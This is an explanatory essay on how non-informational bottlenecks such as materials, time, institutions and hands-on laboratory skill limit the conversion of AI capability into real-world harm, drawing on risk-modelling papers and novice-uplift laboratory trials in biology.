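# Non-informational bottlenecks between AI capability and real-world harm

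## How AI capability becomes harm, and what a bottleneck is

A non-informational bottleneck is a step or input that holds back an outcome and that better knowledge, instructions, text or code alone would not remove. For example, an AI system can produce a perfectly written loan application in seconds, but it cannot give the applicant ten years of repayments. A better application therefore barely helps someone with no credit history. Someone who has the history but writes badly may gain a good deal from the same AI system, so the bottleneck depends on the person as well as the task.

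People who study the risks of AI ask whether AI systems could help someone carry out a cyberattack, run a fraud, manipulate an electorate or build a biological weapon. Much of the help AI can give is information, but many of these harms also require other things, such as materials, a laboratory, months of waiting or the consent of a bank. As long as one of those requirements is still hard to meet, AI can get much better at the rest of the task without a matching rise in damage. Damage may still rise somewhat, and much of the difficulty is in estimating the increase.

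### From a capability to a harm

A *harm pathway* is the sequence of steps from an intention, or from an AI system's action, to damage. In invoice fraud, for example, a fraudster picks a target, writes a believable message, persuades an employee to pay, and gets the money out of the receiving account before the bank freezes it. AI may write the message, but the fraudster gets nothing if the last step fails.

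Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, uses the phrase "chain of harm" for the events that link the deployment of an AI system to a harmful outcome. The study draws on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, and concludes that the risk of harm has so far tracked model capability only weakly. Many of the cases involved simple systems built for a single purpose. Hoffmann points out that the database relies on journalists and so favours cases that attract attention. Because it records past harms, it is also a poor guide to rare and very large ones.

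An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute objects to describing harm as a chain of events that starts with a model. It gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, after which officials treated the broken levee as the hazard and built a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although depleted public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The objection applies to any pathway that starts at the model and stops at the first plausible damage, but it applies less to one whose steps include the surrounding institutions, where many non-informational bottlenecks are found.

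A *threat model* is an explicit account of who could cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. "A hacker could use AI against a hospital" falls short of one, because it leaves out who the hacker is, what the hacker already has and what must happen next. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, begin by fixing an actor, a target and a means of attack. They then estimate how many such actors exist, how many attempts each makes in a year, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, condense this into one line per pathway:

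$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, $h$ is the average damage from a success, and $E[H]$ is the expected harm per year. AI can affect $N$, $P$ or $h$. In an illustrative calculation for cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues assumed that AI would raise the number of attempts and, for some kinds of attacker, the chance of success, while damage per success stayed fixed. About 73% of the added harm came from mass, low-skill attacks such as phishing. That figure rests on the researchers' own assumptions rather than measurements, and they describe the dominance of small attacks as a modelling choice. The calculation shows how total harm could rise without any single attack becoming worse.

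A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI system can do, or help people do, something that could contribute to serious harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That result covers one part of the pathway to harm and does not show whether a novice could get the materials, find somewhere to work and carry the work through. Murray and colleagues make a similar but broader criticism of the companies' safety frameworks, which set thresholds for what a model can do but not for the risk itself.

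*Uplift* is the improvement in what a person can do with AI over what the same person can do without it. Researchers disagree about what "without" means. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) compares a determined user of a model with the same user relying on open documents, search engines and ordinary software. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. If the baseline is instead whatever people already have, it rises as AI spreads, and each new model may show little uplift over the last even though the total gain since 2021 is large. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement, and experiments do not always find one.

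A *bottleneck* is the step or input that currently limits how often, how fast or how severely a harm pathway succeeds. Once somebody overcomes it, another step becomes the limit. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead define a bottleneck as a step that takes a sizeable share of an attacker's resources.

### What information can and cannot supply

Facts, plans, text and code are informational inputs. An AI system can produce them on request, and anyone can copy them with almost no effort. Some non-informational inputs are physical, such as materials, equipment and a place to work. Time is also a non-informational input, because a cell culture grows at its own pace however good the plan is. Others depend on people and institutions, such as a track record, an entry in an official register, a supplier's agreement to sell, and the attention of an audience.

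Several items in that last group look like information. A credit history, for example, is a file, and an AI system could quickly write a convincing one. The lender would ignore it, because a credit history gets its value from being written by someone other than the borrower. The borrower would still lack the past events and someone else's record of them.

The words "by itself" in the definition of a non-informational bottleneck also matter, because AI can affect non-informational inputs, sometimes strongly. A persuasive message may win a supplier's consent, and a good plan may show somebody how to manage with less equipment. These inputs remain non-informational as long as someone or something beyond the text still has to provide them.

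It is disputed whether hands-on skill is a non-informational bottleneck. A cook who has read many books on bread can still make a bad loaf, and laboratory scientists describe much of their craft in similar terms. Such skill is usually called *tacit knowledge*, meaning know-how that people acquire by practice or by working beside others, and that written instructions do not fully capture. Anterola and colleagues classify the main barrier at each stage of a biological attack as informational, physical, tacit or, in one case, institutional. The same paper cites recent work that challenges the tacit label on the grounds that AI systems can now coach people through practical tasks. Researchers have tested this question directly in a laboratory trial of novices. If an AI system can watch people at the bench, correct them and explain what to do, then part of what looked like skill is information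 that people had not been given when they needed it.

The idea that intelligence runs into other limits appeared early in writing about the benefits of AI. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, imagined AI systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and asked what would still slow them down. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, borrowed a habit from economists, who speak of the marginal returns to labour or land: how much extra output one more unit brings. He proposed to ask the same about intelligence, and offered what he called a guess at the factors that limit its returns:

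- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another
- the need for data, as with particle physicists who have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them
- intrinsic complexity, because some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead
- constraints from humans, including laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's habits
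- physical laws

Amodei's list needs some adjustment before it fits harms. Missing data and chaotic systems hold back people who attempt something new, but a fraudster who repeats a known trick doesn't need to discover anything. Human constraints need more adjustment. Amodei assumed an AI system that would not want to break laws or hurt people, so part of the constraint in his account is self-restraint. A criminal has no such restraint and is limited only by other people's refusals, such as a bank that declines a transfer or a supplier that asks questions. Amodei also expected intelligence to be heavily constrained at first but to get around the other factors increasingly over time, except for physical laws.

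### Two ways to do the arithmetic

Amodei illustrates limited returns with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots and gains little from hiring more pilots once it has no spare planes. This is the simplest model of a bottleneck. When each stage passes its work to the next, the whole process runs only as fast as its slowest stage.

Suppose a loan broker can draft 1,000 applications a month and check and submit 800, while the lender has enough staff to interview 5 applicants. The output is 5 interviews a month:

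$$\min(1000,\ 800,\ 5) = 5$$

If AI multiplies the first two rates by 100, the broker drafts 100,000 applications and submits 80,000. The lender still interviews 5 people, so the only change is a longer queue. Amdahl's law in computing is the counterpart for time.

The model needs two qualifications. First, the extra capacity upstream sits idle but remains available. Before AI, the lender could have hired interviewers until it reached 800 a month, when submission would have become the bottleneck. With AI, that point is 80,000 a month, so any later loosening at the lender's end can release far more. Second, the model treats all units as alike. A broker with 80,000 applications to choose from can send the lender the five strongest, which may improve the results even though the count stays at five. Similarly, a firm limit on the number of attacks need not limit how well the attackers choose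 their targets.

A different calculation applies when a single attempt has to get through every step. The chance of success is then the product of the chances at each step. Take four steps that each succeed half the time and a fifth that succeeds 2% of the time:

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.00125$$

| What improves | Chance of success | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00125 (1 in 800) | |
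| The four easier steps become certain | 0.02 (1 in 50) | 16-fold |
| Only the hard step becomes certain | 0.0625 (1 in 16) | 50-fold |

The chance of success cannot exceed 0.02 unless the hard step changes, however good AI becomes at the four easier steps. But that chance has still risen 16-fold. A bottleneck can therefore cap the level of harm even while AI multiplies the risk.

To combine the two models, suppose a scarce input allows only five attempts a month, or 60 a year. At the original odds, those 60 attempts yield an average of 0.075 successes a year, or about one every thirteen years. With the four easier steps perfected, they yield 1.2 a year. Success changes from a rare event to a yearly one even though there are still five attempts a month and the hard step still defeats 98 attempts in 100. Checking only whether the bottlenecks remain would miss this change. The 2% ceiling applies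 to each attempt, so it does not limit the yearly total if the scarce input becomes plentiful and more attempts are possible.

Two honest reports of this uplift can sound very different, because one might describe it as a 16-fold increase in the chance of success and the other as an increase of 1.9 percentage points.

Anterola and colleagues run into this difficulty when they apply the product form to biological attacks. They argue that even very large gains at the information-heavy stages may not raise the chance of success substantially while the physical stages stay hard. That is right in absolute terms, since 0.02 is still a small number, but the increase could still be large as a ratio. They themselves suggest using a ratio, such as a doubling of the chance of success, to trigger stronger safeguards. They would count only gains at the bottleneck stages towards that trigger, because they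 hold that gains at other stages leave the chance of success unchanged. This is true in the minimum model, but in a product it is true only for steps that have nothing left to gain. They judge that AI help with planning is already near its ceiling, so the slip may matter little for future models, but the product still includes whatever AI has already added at that stage.

Economists know the product form as O-ring theory. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, described production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can spoil the result. The encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* traces the name to the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost because its O-ring components failed. Small differences in reliability compound across tasks. A worker or team that gets each of ten tasks right 99% of the time completes all ten about 90% of the time, but one that gets each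 right 90% of the time completes all ten only about 35% of the time. Kremer used this to explain why output and wages rise steeply with skill. The theory also assumes that several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* applies similar reasoning to whole economies, where a problem at any point in a production chain can reduce output.

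When applied to harm pathways, the theory implies that modest AI help with many steps can matter more than a great deal of help with one. If a team's chance of success on each of ten tasks rises from 90% to 99%, each task improves by only a tenth, but the team's overall chance of success becomes about two and a half times what it was.

### When the product misleads

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is exact as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The result can be wrong when an analyst estimates every step for an average person and multiplies those estimates. For example, if two steps each stop nine people in ten and are independent, one person in a hundred gets through both. If both steps require the same skill, whoever passes one will probably pass the other, and the share can approach one in ten. Anterola and colleagues try to avoid this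 error by estimating each stage separately for each class of attacker.

Uncertainty about the inputs also compounds. In their cyber example, Anterola and colleagues varied just two steps over ranges they considered reasonable, and the chance of completing the sequence went from about 0.05 to about 0.12. Estimates for a pathway with many poorly known steps can vary widely, so there is good reason to distrust a single precise figure.

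Steps also vary in how well they are done, not only in whether they succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a set of risk models for attacks on computer systems, treats each step as either succeeding or failing and calls this a strong assumption. Some preparatory steps, such as reconnaissance, arguably cannot fail, but how well an attacker does them affects the odds of success later. AI help with such a step may therefore raise the chance of success at a harder one.

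*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) gives another reason why the ceiling may move. It models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the rest and does them better. The model is theoretical and concerns ordinary jobs, but the mechanism could carry over to harm pathways. If the extra attention raised the hard step in the table from 0.02 to 0.03, perfecting the other four would give a 24-fold gain instead of a 16-fold one, even though AI did not directly improve the hard step. Whether this happens depends on the bottleneck, since more practice may improve a person's laboratory technique but extra attention can't change the age of a bank account.

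### How far one input can stand in for another

In the minimum model, extra information cannot replace a missing plane or interviewer at all. Economists treat this as one end of a range, and describe the range with the constant-elasticity production function:

$$Y = \left(a I^{\rho} + (1-a) M^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

$Y$ is output. $I$ stands here for informational inputs, $M$ for all the others, and $a$ for the weight on information. The number $\sigma$, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily one kind of input replaces the other. Let both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, so that output is also 1, and then multiply the informational input by 100:

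| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the information | Output with unlimited information |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | No limit |
| 2 | 30.25 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |

When the elasticity of substitution is 1 or higher, enough information can make up for any shortage of the other inputs. Below 1, some substitution is possible, but output has a ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, unlimited information can at most double output. The product of probabilities belongs in the row for 1, and has a ceiling only because no probability can exceed 1.

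Nobody has measured this elasticity for a serious harm pathway, so the table cannot be used to determine how dangerous a given AI system is. It does show what people disagree about when one calls a bottleneck firm and another calls it temporary. They may agree entirely about what AI can do but disagree about how far it can replace the scarce input.

Substitution can also happen by changing route. An applicant without a credit history might find a guarantor, or a lender that does not ask. If several independent routes get a person past a step, the chance that at least one works is

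$$p = 1 - \prod_r (1 - p_r)$$

where $p_r$ is the chance of success by route $r$. Three routes at 0.02 each give about 0.059, nearly three times the chance by any one of them. Anterola and colleagues believe that two stages of a biological attack have this form, and warn that a model with one small number for such a stage understates the risk. They also concede that experts dispute whether the alternatives are real, and that the answer may differ between attackers. A route that exists for a well-funded group may be closed to a person working alone.

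Steady gains in AI quality can produce uneven gains in productivity. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model of production as a sequence of steps that people do by hand, do with AI help, or hand over to AI in unbroken runs. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none, even when the machines improve gradually. Both papers are about firms, but if the logic extends to harm pathways, a long period in which better AI changes little would be weak evidence that the next improvement will also change little.

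The most compact statement of how these pieces fit together appears in a paper of October 2026. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the capability of a person who has AI assistance as

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f(C_{\text{user}},\ C_{\text{AI}},\ X)$$

where $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the person can do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ the capability of the AI system, and $X$ the external access available to the two together. The formula is schematic. Its authors have not calibrated it and do not assume that AI always helps. Because they leave $f$ open, it could be a sum, a product or a minimum, and as the table shows, those choices can separate a fifty-fold gain from none.

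Separating $X$ from $C_{\text{AI}}$ is useful because two people with the same AI system can have very different effective capabilities if one of them also has a laboratory, an aged bank account or a large following. If a trial gives its AI group better equipment than its control group, the measured uplift from AI will include the effect of the equipment. A trial that supplies everyone with a laboratory measures uplift for people who already have one, and they may be a small share of those who would want to cause the harm.

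## Hands-on laboratory skill, the disputed case

A written laboratory procedure can work for the people who wrote it and fail for everyone else. Scientists usually attribute this to tacit knowledge, the know-how that the written procedure leaves out. If this know-how cannot be put into words, AI systems cannot supply it, and inexperience will keep preventing amateur biological attacks however good the models become. But if it simply hasn't been written down, an AI adviser could supply much of it.

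In principle, researchers can test for a non-informational bottleneck by giving a novice the right instruction at the moment of need. If the novice still fails, something other than information is missing. The experiments so far have not tested this cleanly, largely because the AI systems in them often gave the wrong instruction.

### Five years at Stepnogorsk

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues that tacit knowledge is a lasting barrier. Her *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes predictions since the 1980s that each new technology would "de-skill" the making of biological weapons. Synthetic biology and the gene-editing tool CRISPR prompted the same warnings that AI prompts now. On this reading of the history, the main obstacles for weapons programmes were building and keeping know-how, fitting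 the stages of the work together, and adapting procedures to the places where they were used, rather than getting access to technology.

The main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. An institute in Russia designed it and sent extensive protocols and samples to a production plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Even with these, the plant's staff took five years to make the weapon, and they succeeded only after a team from the Russian institute came to work beside them. The team supplied the missing knowledge, but adapting the procedure to the plant's equipment, expertise and local conditions took three more years of experiments. The resulting weapon differed from the Russian original. Similarly, the facility that was to produce the Soviet smallpox weapon had documents and samples but still needed the designers on site.

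Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains such failures by where know-how resides. Individuals have personal knowledge, some of it unconscious, which they pass on only by working side by side for a long time. Teams have communal knowledge that no member fully possesses, so it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations hold more know-how in their culture and the way they arrange work, which can help or hinder learning. No single person can have all of this knowledge, but on this account a programme needs it all to repeat past work.

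Some analysts reply that AI differs from a document because it can guide people step by step and help when something goes wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that people without the relevant background cannot tell whether the guidance is correct, and that recent experiments have found critical errors in AI-generated protocols. Even flawless verbal guidance would not give anybody manual skill or the judgement to adapt a procedure to a particular laboratory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also objects that most assessments stop once somebody has an agent, although a weapon needs several further stages, each with its own skills. Secret programmes tend to start with little expertise and, because they have to avoid detection, to organise themselves in ways that hinder learning.

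Stepnogorsk is good evidence that documents can be insufficient even for professional staff who have samples. It is weaker evidence about AI, because an AI can answer questions and a written protocol cannot. There is also no way to tell how much of their help the visitors could have given by answering questions remotely.

The five years also involved two different bottlenecks. Scientists in Russia already had some of the knowledge the staff lacked. The staff had to discover the rest by experiment, because nobody had yet made the weapon in that plant. A better adviser might have helped them choose the experiments, but they would still have had to run them and wait for the results.

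The Stepnogorsk plant, which did eventually succeed, was producing a weapon for a state. Its troubles are therefore direct evidence about large programmes but only weak evidence about a person attempting something much smaller. That person would also have far less support than the plant's staff, so it is not obvious whether they would find the work easier or harder.

### SecureBio's reply

The opposite case comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on the roughly 60 years of laboratory experience they and four colleagues have between them. They accept that tacit knowledge exists, but object that the phrase covers everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure that nobody has seen before. They argue that treating these as a single barrier makes it look higher than it is.

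Jia and colleagues first distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge, following earlier research. *Weak* tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down, or already has, but that remains implicit or hard to find in practice. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily experience. *Communal* tacit knowledge lies in coordinated expertise, as in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of teams, although Jia and colleagues think some of it may still be weak or somatic.

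For judging risk they prefer to rank skills by how long a person takes to learn them:

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adjusting a procedure to equipment, scale or local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

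Jia and colleagues call expert judgement, at the bottom of the table, a legitimate barrier. They consider the basic skills a weak one because training material is plentiful and well documented, people can become competent within weeks, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. As evidence that ordinary people can acquire these skills, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, the 7,500 students who compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems, and the amateurs who work in community laboratories or at home.

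Those numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work. They are weaker evidence that people can learn it alone, since most students have an instructor who notices their mistakes. The first row of the table therefore gives an estimate of days with supervision and weeks without it.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Jia and colleagues allow months to years for adapting a procedure to local conditions, and at Stepnogorsk that took three years. The two sides disagree about which skills a harmful outcome requires. Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts every stage up to a working weapon, and most of those stages require skills from the lower half of the table. Specialists cannot easily settle this in public, because proving the point about the simplest path would mean publishing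 that path in detail.

The word "tacit" also does not specify how hard a skill is to acquire, and an entirely non-informational bottleneck can still be a minor one. Reading does not produce muscle memory, but a few weeks of practice does, and that is not a great obstacle to somebody who has somewhere to practise.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest public experiment on the question took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 people could also use the newest large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic,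 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous biology. All participants first had four hours of training in using LLMs. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

Participants then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory equipped and stocked by the organisers. For each task they received an objective but no procedure, and they had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The first task was a warm-up exercise in measuring small volumes. The next three, the *core sequence*, were keeping cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. A fifth task was to measure a quantity of RNA. Together the tasks imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence, although participants did them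 as separate exercises. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

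The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but nine completions in total are too few to support a conclusion in either direction. The 95% interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than they expected. They calculated that, at the observed success rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

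The evidence is clearer for cell culture. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance across all participants (P = 0.059) but passes it among those who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests, so one modest positive result calls for some caution. But the AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, and with fewer attempts.

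In an analysis not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that success on a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times as likely with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). If three tasks in a row were independent and each gained 1.42-fold, multiplying the gains would predict a gain of about 2.9-fold for the sequence. The trial showed no sign of such compounding. That may be because the tasks were not independent, since people who were good at one tended to be good at the next.

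Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead at every step except the final completion of the cloning task. This is less decisive than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a few people who got further can raise the count at many steps. In a model that accounts for this ordering, the probability of a real benefit was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The pattern would appear if AI helped people start the tasks but not finish them, or if its help needed more than eight weeks to lead to completed tasks.

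Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, treats the main result as grounds for some confidence that the effect was not large. The pooled estimate is better support for this, because it makes an average gain above 2.6-fold on a single task unlikely. Both results apply only to mid-2025 models used by people with four hours of training.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which is consistent with people learning some of this work by watching it. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to a model. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while the group without models became more confident that models would have helped.

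The tacit-knowledge account fits the results of the two main tasks badly. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and judging the health of cells by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. But more than half of the participants managed it with only the internet, and AI helped more with it than with any other task. Molecular cloning went much worse, even though part of it, reading DNA sequences and choosing materials, can be done at a desk. Hong and colleagues noticed that the models often got this part wrong.

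### Wrong advice that looked like clumsy hands

In November 2026, SecureBio and the research institute RAND returned to the cloning task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., 2026) compares the AI group's conversations with the models with the participants' laboratory notebooks.

Before starting lab work, each participant had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and decide how to join them. The original analysis counted a choice as correct if the materials requested included the right pieces. By that measure, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials chose correctly. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) produced the correct result, so the other 44 appeared to have known what to do but failed at the physical work.

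But many people had asked for several pieces, the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. Because the coding rule looked at requests, it passed them as correct, and their failures moved on to the next stage, where they looked like failures of technique. Rodriguez and colleagues recoded everybody by what the notebooks recorded for their last attempt:

| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group | Share of the stage before |
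|---|---|---|
| Entered the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a workable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

So 31 of the 60 people who asked for materials made a last attempt that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Of the 29 whose attempt could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as the highest the bench success rate could be, and concede that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. People who sort out a confusing choice may also be more careful at the bench, which would make the 29 better than average. If none of the other 31 would have succeeded even with the right choices, the rate among all 60 would be 20%, close to the original analysis's estimate. Coding by the last attempt may also push the figure up, because somebody who started with the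 right pieces, failed for lack of technique and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having chosen badly. With only 29 people in the group, the 95% interval around the 41% runs from roughly 26% to 59%.

By the product form from the previous section, if all 60 people had made the right choices and then succeeded at the bench at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. The number would have been lower if the 31 who chose wrongly were less able than the 29 who chose correctly. Advice that corrected this one kind of error would therefore have roughly doubled success on the task at best. Bench work would have remained the stage with the lowest success rate, since 17 of the 29 people with a sound plan still failed.

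Some of those 17 failures may not have been caused by a lack of tacit knowledge. The participants were also following AI advice on how to do the work, and some of that advice may have been wrong too. The recoding separates the choice of materials and method from everything that came afterwards, but it does not show whether a later failure came from poor instructions or poor execution.

It also covers only the AI group, so it explains less well why that group did no better than the internet group than why so few of its members finished. In the original trial, the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but that comparison uses the same generous measure of a correct request. We can say only that AI gave little advantage at a step where it should have given a large one.

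The result does not fully support either side of the dispute over tacit knowledge. SecureBio can point out that 27 of the 44 supposed failures of skill involved a wrong choice of materials or method, which a better model could prevent. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had predicted that novices would be unable to recognise bad guidance, and people in this trial spent laboratory time on wrong choices that an experienced scientist would probably have caught. How much novices need that judgement depends on how often the adviser is wrong, so a more accurate adviser could greatly reduce the need without the novices learning anything.

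### What smaller trials and desk work add

Two earlier bench experiments are far too small to measure uplift. In one, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to get bacteria to make a harmless protein, which took three days. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, as did one of the five without it. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded either way, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the AI group about 26% of the time.

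After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the internet group, but its counts for the two attempts, one success in each, add up to two. The gap is therefore one or two people. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so nobody in either group really worked unaided.

Romero-Severson and colleagues describe how AI advice can go wrong in a laboratory. While preparing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, expecting beginners to prefer it to text. People found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The text-based model used in the final study seemed to avoid this, but its answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed people down. A printed manual has the same two weaknesses, because it may describe equipment the reader doesn't have and can't be adjusted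 to give only the detail the reader needs.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an even smaller trial from 2024, in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of the company's model Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no evidence of uplift. It also found that all the participants, including those without AI, did surprisingly well, and inferred that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many have suggested.

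That inference doesn't depend on any difference between the groups. The people without AI are more useful for studying tacit knowledge, because they show how far beginners get with no teacher or adviser. In Anthropic's trial they completed basic work, at Los Alamos one or two of five completed a three-day procedure, and in the Active Site trial 55% kept cells growing to the required standard within eight weeks. Many beginners can therefore manage an individual technique, which fits well with SecureBio's estimate that people can learn routine technique unsupervised in weeks. But few can complete a series of techniques, as only 5 of Active Site's 76 internet users finished the whole core sequence.

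AI helps novices much more when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested 57 people without biological training on sets of difficult questions and programming problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Their average accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI, or about three and a half times as high. The abstract gives the figure as "4.16 times more accurate", with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

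These models were of the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, so model quality does not explain why the gain was so much smaller in laboratory work. One possible explanation is that laboratory work requires manual skill. Another is that answering a question is a much shorter task than running a project for weeks, in which one bad choice early on can spoil all the later work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes from these two studies that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It also says that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

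In the computer study, AI made no significant difference on one of the eight sets of tasks, with people who had it scoring 53% and people without it 58%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed AI's advantage, since participants only had to interpret the paper and not find it. This explanation remains a guess, because refused requests and a missing part of the instructions also affected that set. If it is right, AI helps novices partly by giving them the relevant document when they need it.

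The models working alone also often scored higher than novices who used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49%, while people with access to several models scored 25%. So information was being lost between the model and the person even when the task involved no physical work. Some of the missing uplift in the laboratory probably also comes from asking the wrong question or trusting the wrong answer, and has little to do with manual skill.

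The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is more worried about AI's effect on laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports findings from the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing. AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as the internet alone did, and the institute tested feasibility in a real laboratory. Its internal studies also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first finding concerns writing plans, where AI is strongest. The second is consistent with the Active Site trial, in which four people completed the core sequence with AI, but showing that AI made the difference would require a comparison group. Hong and colleagues place the institute's laboratory work among studies that had ten or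 fewer participants, lasted a short time, or both.

### The missing trial with 2026 models

All of these bench trials used models that are now at least a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the cloning task, and that they handle badly written questions much better. Both improvements matter for novices, who write bad questions and cannot spot mistakes. But these findings concern the models' advice and don't show whether a person would have understood it, trusted it and carried it out. The gap between novices and models working alone in the computer study is a reason not to assume so.

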